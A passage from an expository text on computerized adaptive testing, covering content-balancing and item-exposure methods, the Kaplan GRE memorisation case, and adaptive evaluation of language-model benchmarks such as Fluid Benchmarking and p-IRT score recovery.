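The choice of method mattered most when the content categories differed in difficulty, which is also when selecting items by information alone gives strong and weak candidates different content. In the item bank where they did, the shadow test could have matched the precision of the Kingsbury and Zara test with up to nine fewer items, and that of the priority index with up to four fewer. In the other bank it could have used at most three fewer. The shadow test left little room for improvement, since even a procedure that knew each candidate's true ability could only have reduced the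 standard error from 0.419 to 0.415.

When the rules required only a minimum of five items per category, the methods were equally precise. These minimums took up half of the test, and every method could choose freely in the other half. The priority index again did worse when Bengs and colleagues added limits on the position of the correct answer. Its standard error was 0.429, compared with 0.419 for the shadow test, a difference equivalent to up to five items.

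Speed is no longer a good reason to avoid the shadow test. Van der Linden and Veldkamp reported in 2002 that an ordinary computer took less than a second to assemble one, and in these simulations the average time never exceeded 30 milliseconds. In theory, the worst case could take far longer, because the time to solve an integer programme can grow exponentially with the size of the item bank. The practical difficulty is the solver, which someone has to choose, integrate into the testing software and sometimes license. Born and Frey note that free solvers can handle smaller sets of rules, but that test makers must check this case by case.

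The simpler methods differ more in how well they meet the content rules than in their precision. Cheng and Chang found that the priority index led to fewer rule violations than weighted deviations and measured ability equally well. *A Comparison of Four Item-Selection Methods for Severely Constrained CATs* (He, Diao and Hauser, 2014) compared both with the shadow test and the weighted penalty model. The weighted penalty model, which builds on a 1995 method by Segall and Davey, gives each item a penalty based on the content rules and the item's information, and favours items with small penalties. According to Born and Frey's summary, the three simpler methods did not differ significantly in precision, but the weighted penalty model met the rules best. It also needed the most maintenance, while the priority index needed the least.

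The weighted penalty model sorts items into groups before it compares them, so it avoids an item that would exceed a maximum as long as a better one is available. In a simulation in *Weighted Penalty Model for Content Balancing in CATS* (Shin, Chien and colleagues, 2009), nearly all the 12-item tests satisfied all 21 rules. *Customizable Bayesian adaptive testing with Python* describes a free software package that includes the method.

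In *A Comparison of Two Procedures for Constrained Adaptive Test Construction* (Robin, van der Linden and colleagues, 2005), ETS compared its own weighted deviations method with the shadow test under conditions typical of its high-stakes examinations. The report's authors include an inventor of each method. In simulations, the shadow test did as well or slightly better on precision and content, while weighted deviations appeared slightly better at limiting how often each item was used. A test maker with a well-tuned weighted deviations system would therefore gain little precision by switching. The stronger reason to switch is that the shadow test guarantees that every test obeys the rules.

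That guarantee need not reduce precision much. Van der Linden and Reese (1998), who introduced the shadow test in *A model for optimal constrained adaptive testing*, simulated tests with 753 LSAT items and 433 constraints. At realistic test lengths, the constraints caused no loss of efficiency. Stocking and Swanson's verbal test lost precision with far fewer rules, so the number of rules is a poor predictor of how much precision is lost. The loss depends more on whether the bank has good items of every required kind at every level of ability.

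### Dead ends

A method that chooses item by item can use up the items it will need later. Suppose a two-item test must contain one algebra and one geometry item, and also one multiple-choice and one open-answer item. The bank has three items:

| Item | Subject | Format | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Multiple choice | 1.00 |
| 2 | Algebra | Open answer | 0.80 |
| 3 | Geometry | Multiple choice | 0.50 |

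Item 1 is the most informative and breaks no rule, so a method that checks only the next item gives it first. The second item must then be an open-answer geometry item, but the bank has none. Only items 2 and 3 together satisfy all the rules. The shadow-test method assembles this test before the candidate answers anything, and gives item 2 first.

After item 1, the quotas for algebra and for multiple choice are both full. Item 2 is an algebra item and item 3 is multiple choice, so both have a priority index of zero and the method has no basis for choosing between them. Two modifications of the index, developed by He and colleagues for such cases, let the test continue, but no choice after item 1 can satisfy both rules.

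Shin and colleagues explain that the weighted deviations method projects the properties of the finished test, whereas the shadow test method projects an actual test. The weighted deviations method projects only proportions, which don't show how many items have two properties at once. For example, a bank may contain plenty of geometry items and plenty of open-answer items but none that are both.

With a single set of separate categories, any partial test within its limits can grow into a complete one, as long as each category has enough items. This is why the relaxed quota method works. Bengs and colleagues show that completion is not guaranteed when a second set of categories cuts across the first. It is also not guaranteed when each category has both a minimum and a maximum. Efficient algorithms exist for two sets of rules, but they too have to plan the whole test. For three or more sets,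 no known algorithm is fast in every case, and test makers rely on solvers that are fast in practice.

### When the bank cannot satisfy the rules

Even the shadow test cannot produce a test that meets every rule if the item bank does not contain one. Wang and Zhang (2015), in *Effects of Item Bank Design and Item Selection Methods on Content Balance*, warn that with any method and any finite bank, suitable items may run out before the test has met its specification. When they do, the shadow test's optimisation problem has no solution, so the test maker has to add items or relax a rule. The weighted deviations method still produces a test, but breaks the rules that add least to the weighted sum.

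Researchers disagree somewhat about how often a strict programme has no solution. Swanson and Stocking found this much more likely with hundreds of overlapping rules, so they turned the rules into weighted goals. Van der Linden and Veldkamp write that it is never a problem in practice, and that if it did occur it would point to a flaw in the item bank. The law school simulation, which had 433 constraints, partly supports them because it shows that a long list of rules can still leave many legal tests.

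A test maker can check before testing begins whether any test drawn from the item bank meets the content rules. The rules and the bank are the same for every candidate, and only the information values change with ability. A test that meets the rules for one candidate therefore meets them for all, so solving the programme once is enough.

With weighted deviations, test developers have to check for violations separately at each level of ability. In Stocking and Swanson's verbal test, violations tended to occur when items with a particular property were concentrated at certain difficulties, so candidates at those levels received the unbalanced tests. Adding items at the difficulties where they are missing would reduce the violations, but Stocking and Swanson caution that writing them may cost too much.

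The single check does not cover exposure limits. When van der Linden and Veldkamp add these limits to the shadow test, some items become unavailable to some candidates. Even if the full bank can satisfy the content rules, the items left for a particular candidate may not. The procedure then drops the exposure limits for that candidate and keeps the content rules.

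## Limiting how often each item is used in educational tests

Content rules do not limit how often a procedure uses any one item. If the same items keep coming up, candidates can memorise them and pass them on. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) faced this problem with the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which it began offering as an adaptive test in November 1993. The paper version had new questions on each of its few test dates, but candidates could take the adaptive version on almost any day, so ETS had to reuse questions continuously.

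In 1994 Kaplan, a test-preparation company, sent employees to take the adaptive test and memorise its questions. Judge Motz (1997), in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*, counted 22 of them. Four took the test in August, when ETS was still using its first item bank. The other 18 took it between late October and early December and saw items from a second bank. Kaplan used their reports to compile a list of about 200 questions then in use. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), Kaplan told ETS that its employees had collected 70 to 80 per cent of the questions.

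ETS received the list on 10 December. It suspended the adaptive test for the last week of the month, resumed it in January on a reduced schedule, and began to rotate several item banks. It also sued Kaplan. The case number on Motz's opinion shows that ETS filed the lawsuit in 1994, although the Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams* dates it to January 1995. Motz dismissed most of the claims in 1997 and left the copyright question for trial. ETS and Kaplan settled in January 1998. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reports that Kaplan agreed to pay $150,000 and to stop memorising and reproducing ETS questions. Kaplan also acknowledged that it had no evidence that students had cheated.

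Accounts differed on how easily ordinary students could have done the same. Motz thought a jury could find that Kaplan, wanting to discredit the test, had exaggerated how easy it was. But *ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, an advocacy group critical of ETS, quotes sworn testimony from ETS's own president that "one or two good memorizers" could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage. The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) reports that ETS faced the problem again in 2002, when it learned that candidates in China, South Korea and Taiwan had posted memorised questions on websites, and that some had greatly improved their verbal scores as a result.

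A large item bank offers less protection than its size suggests, because adaptive tests use it unevenly. Wainer (2000), in *CATs*, writes that 15 to 20 per cent of a bank commonly supplies more than half of the items that candidates see. Eggen (2001), in *Overexposure and underexposure of items in computerized adaptive testing*, found a similar pattern in simulations with a Dutch mathematics bank of 680 items. Under maximum-information selection, one item appeared in 68 per cent of tests, while 66 per cent of the bank never appeared. About 100 of the unused items were too hard for the test. Eggen also tried a rule for pass/fail tests that chooses the items most informative at the pass mark. This rule gave the same 22 items to every candidate and left 90 per cent of the bank unused.

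### Measuring item use

Test makers track three quantities. The exposure rate of an item is the share of all tests in which it appears. The unused share is the proportion of items in the bank that never appear in a test. Test overlap is the average share of items that two candidates have in common, so it indicates how much of the test a candidate could learn in advance from one earlier candidate.

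For tests of fixed length, the exposure rates determine the average overlap. Suppose every test has L items from a bank of N, and rᵢ is the exposure rate of item i. If the number of tests is large, the chance that two tests picked at random both contain item i is rᵢ². Two tests therefore share Σrᵢ² items on average, and dividing by the length gives

overlap = Σrᵢ² / L

Since every test has L items, the exposure rates add up to L and their mean is L/N. Their variance S² is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean:

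S² = Σrᵢ²/N − (L/N)²

Solving this for Σrᵢ² and dividing by L gives the formula that Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999) derive in *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate*:

overlap = (N/L)S² + L/N

The second term is the lowest overlap the bank allows, which a test maker reaches only by using all items equally often. The first term is the additional overlap due to uneven use. In the following example, each test draws ten items from a bank of 100. The last column shows the share of a new candidate's test that at least one of 18 randomly chosen earlier candidates has seen.

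| How the procedure uses the bank | Unused share | Overlap with one earlier candidate | Seen by at least one of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 items at a rate of 0.10 | 0% | 10% | 85% |
| 40 items at a rate of 0.25 | 60% | 25% | 99% |
| 20 items at a rate of 0.50 | 80% | 50% | Over 99% |

Kaplan's claims about the GRE would put the test in the last row of the table. A spokesperson told The Daily Pennsylvanian that someone who took the test twice within six months would know half of the questions. ETS denied that students could have cheated by memorising earlier questions.

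Using items more evenly helps a great deal against a candidate who talks to one friend, but much less against an organised group. Even in the first row, 18 people with perfect memories would together remember most of the items on the next candidate's test. Before the adaptive GRE was launched, an ETS test designer wrote that no amount of exposure control could rule out a group that memorised and shared items. A test maker facing such a group has to replace or rotate the items before the group can use them.

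The formula also explains why a larger bank may not reduce overlap. An item that the procedure never selects has an exposure rate of zero, so it adds nothing to Σrᵢ². Adding 100 such items to the bank in the last row would leave the overlap at 50 per cent. In one simulation that Chen and colleagues discuss, doubling the bank from 360 to 720 items lowered the overlap of 30-item tests only from 37 to 34 per cent.

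Wainer (2000) reached the same conclusion from the costs in *Rescuing Computerized Testing by Breaking Zipf's Law*. Writing twice as many items costs about twice as much, but with the exposure controls of the time, security appeared to grow only with the logarithm of the bank's size. Each further gain in security of the same size would therefore require doubling the bank again, which soon becomes unaffordable.

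The item bank must still have some minimum size. Chen and colleagues cite a guideline that overlap in college admissions tests should not exceed 15 per cent. Even if every item is used equally often, this requires a bank at least 6.7 times as long as the test. With a bank ten times as long, the variance of the exposure rates must stay below 0.005.

Choosing items at random would bring the variance in item use close to zero but lose most of the benefit of adaptive testing. In Eggen's simulations, random selection raised the average test length from 27.6 to 33.7 items and lowered the share of correct pass/fail decisions from 95.1 to 91.0 per cent. Exposure control methods therefore use less randomness, or change the order in which the procedure draws items from the bank.

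### Random choice among the best items

The simplest methods pick at random from a short list of the most informative items. In McBride and Martin's 1983 version, the first item comes from the best five, the second from the best four, and so on. From the fifth item onwards, the procedure always gives the best one. Kingsbury and Zara's randomesque method keeps the list the same length throughout the test.

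With a list of five, each of the five items comes first in about 20 per cent of tests, so candidates no longer all get the same first item. The method does not guarantee that items stay near that rate later in the test, because an item can be on the short list at several points and for candidates of many different abilities. Georgiadou and colleagues report that test makers have to find a good list length by trial and error, and that a length that works for one bank may not work for another.

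List length made a clear difference in studies by Davis and by Davis and Dodd, which Georgiadou and colleagues review. With items that allow partial credit, lists of three left exposure and overlap too high. Lists of six controlled both about as well as a much more complex method, with little loss of precision. Lists of six may be enough for a small school test, where nobody has much reason to organise item theft.

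### Capping exposure by simulation

Sympson and Hetter's 1985 method sets a maximum exposure rate for every item. It distinguishes between selecting an item and giving it to the candidate. When the procedure selects item i, it gives the item only with probability kᵢ. The exposure rate is therefore

P(given) = kᵢ × P(selected)

Suppose the cap is 20 per cent and the procedure selects an item in 80 per cent of tests. Then k is set to 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, so candidates get the item in a quarter of the tests in which the procedure selects it. In the rest, the procedure sets the item aside for the remainder of the test and moves on to the next best one.

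In this example the procedure turns the item down in 60 per cent of all tests. Other items take its place, and some of them may now exceed the cap, so one calculation is not enough. The test maker finds the values of k by repeated simulation:

1. Set k to 1 for every item.
2. Simulate a large number of tests, for instance 1,000, and record how often the procedure selects each item.
3. For each item selected more often than the cap allows, set k to the cap divided by its selection rate. Set k to 1 for all other items.
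4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the highest exposure rate is close to the cap.

In the third step, Eggen also requires at least as many items with k = 1 as there are items in the longest test, so that the procedure can't run out of items by rejecting too many.

Chen and colleagues describe a simulation of 20-item tests drawn from 360 mathematics items from the ACT, an American college admissions test. Without exposure control, the overlap was about 30 per cent, and balancing the content hardly changed it. Adding Sympson and Hetter's method with a cap of 0.20 reduced the overlap to below 10 per cent. The lowest possible overlap for this bank and test length was 5.6 per cent.

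Overlap depends on the variance of all the exposure rates, so a cap on the highest rate controls it only indirectly. The cap is still an upper limit on the average overlap, because Σrᵢ² cannot exceed the cap times L if no rate exceeds the cap. To reach a lower target, a test maker can use the method in *Controlling item exposure and test overlap in computerized adaptive testing*, which extends Sympson and Hetter's procedure to control the variance as well.

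The main disadvantage is the repeated simulation, since the values of k are valid for only one bank and one population of candidates. Georgiadou and colleagues describe a study by Chang and Harris in which deleting items from a bank made the old values unsuitable, so the test maker had to recalculate them. This is awkward for security, because a test maker who discovers a leaked item wants to remove it immediately.

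### Saving discriminating items for later

A cap limits how often the most popular items are used, but it doesn't change the order of selection. The procedure still uses highly discriminating items first, when the ability estimate is too rough to use them well.

Chang and Ying's 1999 method, stratification by discrimination, saves the most discriminating items for the end of the test, when the ability estimate is more reliable. The test maker sorts the bank by discrimination and divides it into strata. For a 30-item test, a bank of 250 items might be divided into five strata of 50, with six items given from each. The test moves from the stratum with the lowest discrimination to the one with the highest. Within each stratum, the procedure gives the item whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate. From the first question, the test uses items that maximum-information selection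 would never choose.

The method works less well if difficult items also tend to be more discriminating, as they often do. The top strata then contain mostly hard items. The few easy items in those strata go to nearly every weak candidate, who may also get items that are too hard. Chang, Qian and Ying solved this problem in 2001 by dividing the bank into small blocks of similar difficulty. With 250 items and five strata, there are 50 blocks of five. The least discriminating item in each block goes into the first stratum, the next into the second, and so on. Every stratum therefore covers the whole range of difficulty.

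In *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing*, Barrada, Mazuela and Olea simulated both versions on 20 banks of this size. They measured the unevenness of item use with a chi-squared statistic, which the formula above converts into overlap. The lowest possible overlap was 12 per cent.

| Difficulty and discrimination | Blocks | Error of ability estimate | Overlap |
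|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | No | 0.289 | 15.5% |
| Unrelated | Yes | 0.290 | 13.9% |
| Correlated at 0.5 | No | 0.302 | 19.2% |
| Correlated at 0.5 | Yes | 0.291 | 13.9% |

Where difficulty and discrimination were correlated, the blocks reduced overlap and improved accuracy. The researchers were surprised that the blocks also reduced overlap where the two were unrelated. Barrada, Mazuela and Olea then took guessing into account. They sorted items by maximum information instead of discrimination alone, and matched items to candidates using the ability level at which each item's information peaks. This lowered the error by about 5 per cent and had almost no effect on overlap.

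Stratification sets no maximum exposure rate, so some items can still appear too often if the bank is small relative to the length of the test. Leung, Chang and Hau therefore combined stratification with Sympson and Hetter's method. Results for items that allow partial credit are mixed. Of the studies that Georgiadou and colleagues review, one by Pastor, Dodd and Chang found that stratification reduced exposure and overlap with a minimal loss of precision, while one by Davis found that it performed poorly on every measure.

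The progressive method, which Revuelta and Ponsoda proposed in 1998, has a similar aim but does not divide the bank. It gives each unused item a weight that combines chance with information:

wᵢ = (1 − s)Rᵢ + sIᵢ

Here Iᵢ is the item's information at the current estimate, Rᵢ is a random number between zero and the highest information of any unused item, and s is the fraction of the test that the candidate has completed. The procedure gives the item with the largest weight, so it chooses the first item at random and the last ones almost entirely by information.

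Suppose the best item has an information of 1.00 and a random number of 0.30, while a weak item has an information of 0.20 and a random number of 0.90. A quarter of the way through the test, the best item has a weight of 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 1.00 = 0.48 and the weak item has a weight of 0.73, so the test selects the weak item. Three quarters of the way through, the same random numbers give weights of 0.83 and 0.38, so the test selects the best item. Eggen describes a variant that increases s faster, for example so that chance affects selection only in the first half of the test.

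Revuelta and Ponsoda found that the progressive method left fewer items unused and still measured ability well. The method doesn't cap exposure, so they suggested combining it with a simple restriction that makes an item unavailable while its exposure rate is at a set maximum. Georgiadou and colleagues report that Boyd tested this combination in 2003 on tests made up of reading passages. All the methods she compared had similar precision. Random choice from a short list used only about 70 per cent of the passages. Sympson and Hetter's method and the combined method both kept to their caps, but the former used the bank very poorly, while the combined method used every passage. A later version of the combined method also did well in *A Comparison of Exposure Control Procedures in CATs Using the 3PL Model*, where it used almost all of a large bank, while randomesque selection, Sympson and Hetter's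 method and selection without any control used about 52 per cent or less.

### Adjusting the limits during testing

Van der Linden and Veldkamp's eligibility method removed the need for simulations before testing. Before each test, it uses a random draw for every item to determine whether the candidate may receive it. The test then proceeds as usual with the eligible items. In a shadow test, each excluded item adds the constraint xᵢ = 0.

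After each candidate, the procedure updates the probability that an item is eligible. If P(E) is the item's current probability of being eligible and P(A) its exposure rate so far, the new probability is

cap × P(E) / P(A)

or 1 if this is larger than 1. (The full formula also allows for tests in which the procedure has to drop the exposure limits.) Suppose the cap is 0.25, and an item that was eligible for everyone has appeared in half of all tests. Its new probability is 0.25 × 1/0.50 = 0.50. If its exposure rate later falls to 0.20, the probability rises to 0.25 × 0.50/0.20 = 0.63. The method therefore corrects itself in both directions.

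Van der Linden and Veldkamp tested exposure control on a simulated 50-item version of the LSAT with 433 content constraints. The bank contained 353 separate items and text passages, and exposure rates were capped at 0.25. Without exposure control, 38 of the items and passages exceeded the cap, with an average exposure rate of 0.70. With control, rates exceeded the cap only through random variation, by less than 0.01. The rates were stable after 1,000 candidates. Exposure control had a negligible effect on the accuracy of the ability estimates.

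The loss was so small partly because the cap affected only 38 of the 353 items and passages, and the bank had enough good substitutes for them. The loss would probably be larger with a smaller bank or a much lower cap. *A comparative study of item exposure control methods in computerized adaptive testing*, which compared five methods under different bank sizes and caps, found a clear trade-off between exposure control and precision.

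The method also makes the bank easier to manage. A test maker can remove a leaked item at any time, and the eligibility probabilities of the other items adapt. The test maker can also vary the cap, for example by setting it lower for items that are easy to memorise or for banks used where theft is more likely.

### Why a cap leaves items unused

The exposure rates of all items always add up to the length of the test, so when a cap lowers the rates of the most popular items, the rates of other items must rise. The procedure selects the next best items, which were often in use already, and continues down the list only until it has enough, so unused items can remain unused.

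If no item's exposure rate may exceed a cap, the number of items in use must be at least the test length L divided by the cap. A 25-item test with a cap of 0.25 needs at least 100 items. If the bank holds 500, the other 400 could remain unused without violating the cap.

Barrada, Veldkamp and Olea, in *Multiple Maximum Exposure Rates in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, simulated this case with the eligibility method. The method enforced the cap but left about 60 per cent of the bank unused. They then replaced the single cap with a series of caps that rises from 1/500 for the first item to 0.25 for the last. The first cap is the lowest possible value, so the procedure has to start different candidates on different items.

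With rising caps, the procedure used every item in the bank. One version reduced overlap by 40 per cent and raised the error of the ability estimates by less than 0.01. This works for the same reason as stratification does: the procedure gives less informative items early and keeps the most informative ones for when the estimate is more accurate. In a real bank of 197 English grammar items, where a 20-item test left less choice of items, overlap fell by 27 per cent and error rose by about 0.01.

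Using more of the item bank does not always improve a test. Some items have low discrimination because they are faulty, and a test maker should remove these before requiring the selection procedure to use the rest.

### Limits for each ability level

An exposure rate is an average over all candidates, so an item can have a low rate and still be used heavily within one group. Suppose a bank of 50 items serves five equally large groups of candidates, from very weak to very strong, and each group gets its own ten items. Every item then has an exposure rate of 0.20, and the average overlap between two candidates' tests is 20 per cent, the lowest this bank allows for a ten-item test. Yet any two candidates in the same group take identical tests, so a candidate can learn every question in advance from someone in the same group who has already taken the test.

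Because adaptive tests match items to ability, a very hard item may go to nearly all of the strongest candidates and still have a low exposure rate overall. Stocking and Lewis therefore extended Sympson and Hetter's approach in 1995 by calculating a separate probability for each item at each ability level. The test maker can then set a different cap for each level. The eligibility method allows the same refinement, with a separate random draw for each level.

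According to Georgiadou and colleagues, Chang and Twu compared five methods in 1998 and found that Stocking and Lewis's method kept exposure rates closest to their targets and produced the least overlap. The method also lost some precision, particularly for very weak and very strong candidates. It is more laborious than the original method because it requires extra simulations.

Stocking and Lewis calculated their probabilities for simulated candidates whose true ability they knew. In a real test, the procedure relies on an estimate of ability, and early estimates can put a candidate at the wrong level, so the procedure applies the wrong limits. In later simulations, Stocking and Lewis could not meet different targets for different levels, and basing the probabilities on estimated ability only partly solved the problem. *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing* (van der Linden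 and Choi, 2020) adapts the eligibility method to account for uncertainty in the ability estimates.

No method can make up for a shortage of suitable items. The minimum of L divided by the cap applies separately at each ability level, so a 20-item test with a cap of 0.25 needs at least 80 items suitable for the strongest candidates and 80 for the weakest. If the bank has fewer, the test maker must write more items, accept a higher exposure rate, or use items that measure ability less precisely for candidates at those levels.

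## Keeping coverage when models are tested adaptively

A school test has a specification that settles its content before anyone picks an item selection rule. Benchmarks for language models often lack one, so a developer who wants to test models adaptively must first decide what the result is for. Four aims are common, and they need different items. (The full-benchmark score is the score a model would get if it ran every item.)

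| Aim | Items the test needs | Effect of maximum-information selection |
|---|---|---|
| Place a model on an ability scale | Discriminating items near the model's level | Serves the aim directly |
| Estimate the full-benchmark score | A representative sample, or a way to predict the other answers | Distorts the percentage correct |
| Describe a model's profile by domain | Enough items in every domain | Can leave some domains almost empty |
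| Find failures | Items on which a failure would matter, however unlikely it is | Avoids items that nearly every model passes |

An adaptive test can give an accurate ability estimate even when the percentage correct is misleading. In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 38 models all 2,815 questions from the item bank of a Chinese test for medical students. They then gave each model an adaptive test averaging 37 questions. Ability estimates from the two tests correlated at 0.988, but percentages correct correlated at only 0.912. Qwen2.5-72B answered 73 per cent of the full bank correctly and 56 per cent of its 32 adaptive items. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 46 and 63 per cent.

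Some of these gaps are due to chance, because a percentage based on 24 to 32 answers has a standard error of 8 to 10 points. But matching items to a model's ability also pushes its percentage correct towards 50%, whatever its full-benchmark score. A developer who switches to adaptive selection but still reports percentages correct will therefore publish misleading scores.

Zheng and colleagues also report that both tests ranked all 38 models in the same order. This is surprising because several neighbouring models differed by 0.01 or less on the full bank, while the adaptive test stopped at a standard error of about 0.3.

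### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann and colleagues developed Fluid Benchmarking mainly to track language models during pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and test each one to see whether training is going well.

Fluid Benchmarking calibrated the items of six benchmarks, including MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Each benchmark got its own two-parameter item response model. The 102 language models used for calibration included no fine-tuned or merged models, because clusters of very similar models could skew the item parameters. They also included no relatives of the models to be tested. Fluid Benchmarking uses maximum-information selection and stops after a set number of items, from 10 to 500.

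Hofmann and colleagues tested six models at 61 to 94 checkpoints each. They compared Fluid Benchmarking with two simpler methods that choose items at random. One scores models by percentage correct and the other by an ability estimate, so the comparison separates the effect of scoring from the effect of item selection.

They measured validity by using a model's rank on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same capability. A smaller distance between the predicted and actual ranks means higher validity. They measured variance by adding up the sizes of the changes in a model's score from one checkpoint to the next and dividing by the net change over training. This ratio is about 1 for a score that rises steadily.

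| Items | Measure | Random items, percentage correct | Random items, ability | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Rank distance | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 10 | Variation | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 100 | Rank distance | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 100 | Variation | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | Rank distance | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| 500 | Variation | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Most of the gain in validity comes from the scoring. With 500 items, adaptive selection improves the rank distance by only 0.1, so a developer who can run that many could choose them at random and estimate ability from the answers. Adaptive selection mainly reduces variation. With 50 items, Fluid Benchmarking had a rank distance of 8.8 and a variation of 6.5, compared with 9.1 and 23.8 for the percentage correct on the full benchmarks. A smooth curve can still be inaccurate, because a real but temporary loss of ability during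 training also counts as variation.

These results help to settle an earlier dispute. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) found that estimates based on item response theory made training curves noisier when it examined tinyBenchmarks, which gives every model the same reduced set of items. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed this, measuring a variation of 30.5 with the 100-item tinyBenchmarks subsets. They attribute the noise to the fixed subsets, because adaptive selection from the same benchmarks reduced variation to 6.1.

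Fluid Benchmarking also avoids mislabelled items. Hofmann and colleagues counted an average of 0.75 mislabelled items in a random test of 100 items and 0.01 in an adaptive one, using a version of MMLU in which annotators had marked the errors. Strong models tend to be marked wrong on such items, which lowers the items' discrimination.

The method works less well for models stronger than those used for calibration. Items that no calibration model solved all receive the same maximum difficulty, so the procedure cannot rank them by difficulty. Zheng and colleagues' medical bank, calibrated on students, has a similar limit. Its hardest item has a difficulty of 1.44, while OpenAI's o1 has an ability of 2.25. The adaptive test therefore gave o1 questions that were too easy and needed 73 of them, compared with 23 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

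### What a single scale hides

Hofmann and colleagues first tried one ability scale for all six benchmarks. The model Amber-6.7B got worse on TruthfulQA during training, but its estimated ability on the common scale rose. The common scale gave most weight to TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend, so it did not show that the model was becoming less truthful. They therefore fitted a separate scale to each benchmark.

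A separate scale for a broad benchmark can still hide differences between subjects. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, examined the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 MMLU items in 56 subjects. Professional law has 1,534 items and college physics has 91, so a single scale fitted to all the answers may mostly reflect the large subjects. Across pairs of subjects, the median correlation between models' scores was 0.92 and the lowest was 0.49. About 98 per cent of the models were community variants of a small set of related models, so these correlations may differ in a more diverse set of models.

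A single scale may also describe the strongest models less well. In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Wang (2026) estimated how many independent dimensions 12 benchmarks measure. The estimate would be 1 if all the scores were perfectly correlated and 12 if they were unrelated. It was 2.1 for all 295 models and 4.8 for the top half. Some of this increase is expected, because selecting models with similar average scores weakens correlations. Even so, when Wang repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random halves, the top-scoring model differed between the halves in 92 per cent of trials. A developer choosing between leading models therefore needs more than one ability estimate.

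### Recovering the full-benchmark score

An adaptive test can still yield a full-benchmark score if the developer predicts the answers to the items that the model did not run. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, call their version the performance-IRT estimator, or p-IRT. For a benchmark of N items it is

score = (correct answers on items run + Σ pᵢ over items not run) / N

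where pᵢ is the chance of success on item i at the model's estimated ability.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, all with a discrimination of 1. Sixty are easy (difficulty −2), 20 are medium (difficulty 0) and 20 are hard (difficulty 2). An adaptive test gives a model the 20 medium items. The model gets 10 right, so its estimated ability is 0.

| Items | Number | Chance of success at 0 | Correct answers |
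|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, run | 20 | 0.50 | 10 observed |
| Easy, not run | 60 | 0.88 | 52.8 predicted |
| Hard, not run | 20 | 0.12 | 2.4 predicted |

The estimated full-benchmark score is 65.2 per cent, although the model got only 50 per cent of its adaptive items right.

This estimate relies on the item response model for 80 of the 100 answers. If the model under test would pass only 75 per cent of the easy items, its true score is about 57 per cent and the p-IRT estimate is 8 points too high. Testing more medium items would not reveal the error. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones, which could happen after major changes in architecture or training data. Outdated item parameters can also bias the estimate, so they recommend regularly recalibrating the items with newer models.

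The predictions work well for typical models. With 100 items per benchmark (instead of 14,000 for MMLU), Maia Polo and colleagues estimated full-benchmark scores with an average error of about 2 points. The error stayed within about 4 points for all but one of 99 models, and was only slightly larger for 40 models specialised in fields such as biology or finance. But these results come mainly from fixed subsets that the researchers chose to represent the benchmark. In a preliminary test on MMLU, adaptive selection reduced the error further.

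To limit the bias, Maia Polo and colleagues also combine p-IRT with the score on the items run:

estimate = λ × sample score + (1 − λ) × p-IRT score, with λ = B² / (σ²/n + B²)

Here n is the number of items run, σ² is the variance of a single answer, and B is the typical error of the item response model's predictions, measured on earlier models. If B is 0.03 and σ² is 0.2, the sample score gets a weight of 0.31 with 100 items and 0.82 with 1,000. The formula assumes that the sample score is unbiased, which is true for a random sample but not for maximum-information selection. In the example above, the formula would pull the estimate from 65 towards 50.

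A safer check is to run a random sample of the items that the adaptive test left out. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, describes several methods that correct predictions this way. Suppose the developer runs 20 of the 80 remaining items, and the model gets 12 right where p-IRT predicted 13.8. The predictions are too high by an average of 0.09 per item. Over 80 items that is 7.2 correct answers, which lowers the estimated score from 65 to 58 per cent. With only 20 items, the correction has a standard error of about 6 points, so a real check needs a larger sample.

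### Items that nearly every model passes

An item that 99 per cent of models at a given ability pass provides only about 4 per cent as much information as an equally discriminating item that half of them pass, so maximum-information selection will almost never choose it. Some developers go further and delete such items. Ling and colleagues suggest leaving overly easy or weakly discriminating items out of new versions of established benchmarks. Balkır and colleagues exclude items on which weaker models tend to score higher than stronger ones.

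This makes sense if the aim is to rank models. In a safety test, however, the developer may be looking for rare failures on easy items, such as a medical model that handles difficult diagnoses but recommends a dangerous dose of a common drug. Items on which stronger models do worse can also be important, because they may point to a problem that grows with capability. Some of these items, though, just have wrong labels. Discrimination alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so someone should check the labels before deleting any items.

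Developers often stop using a benchmark once models score close to 100 per cent because they assume that faulty questions cause the remaining errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) questions this assumption, since faulty labels may hide real model errors. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that models with indistinguishable accuracy on standard benchmarks can have substantially different failure rates.

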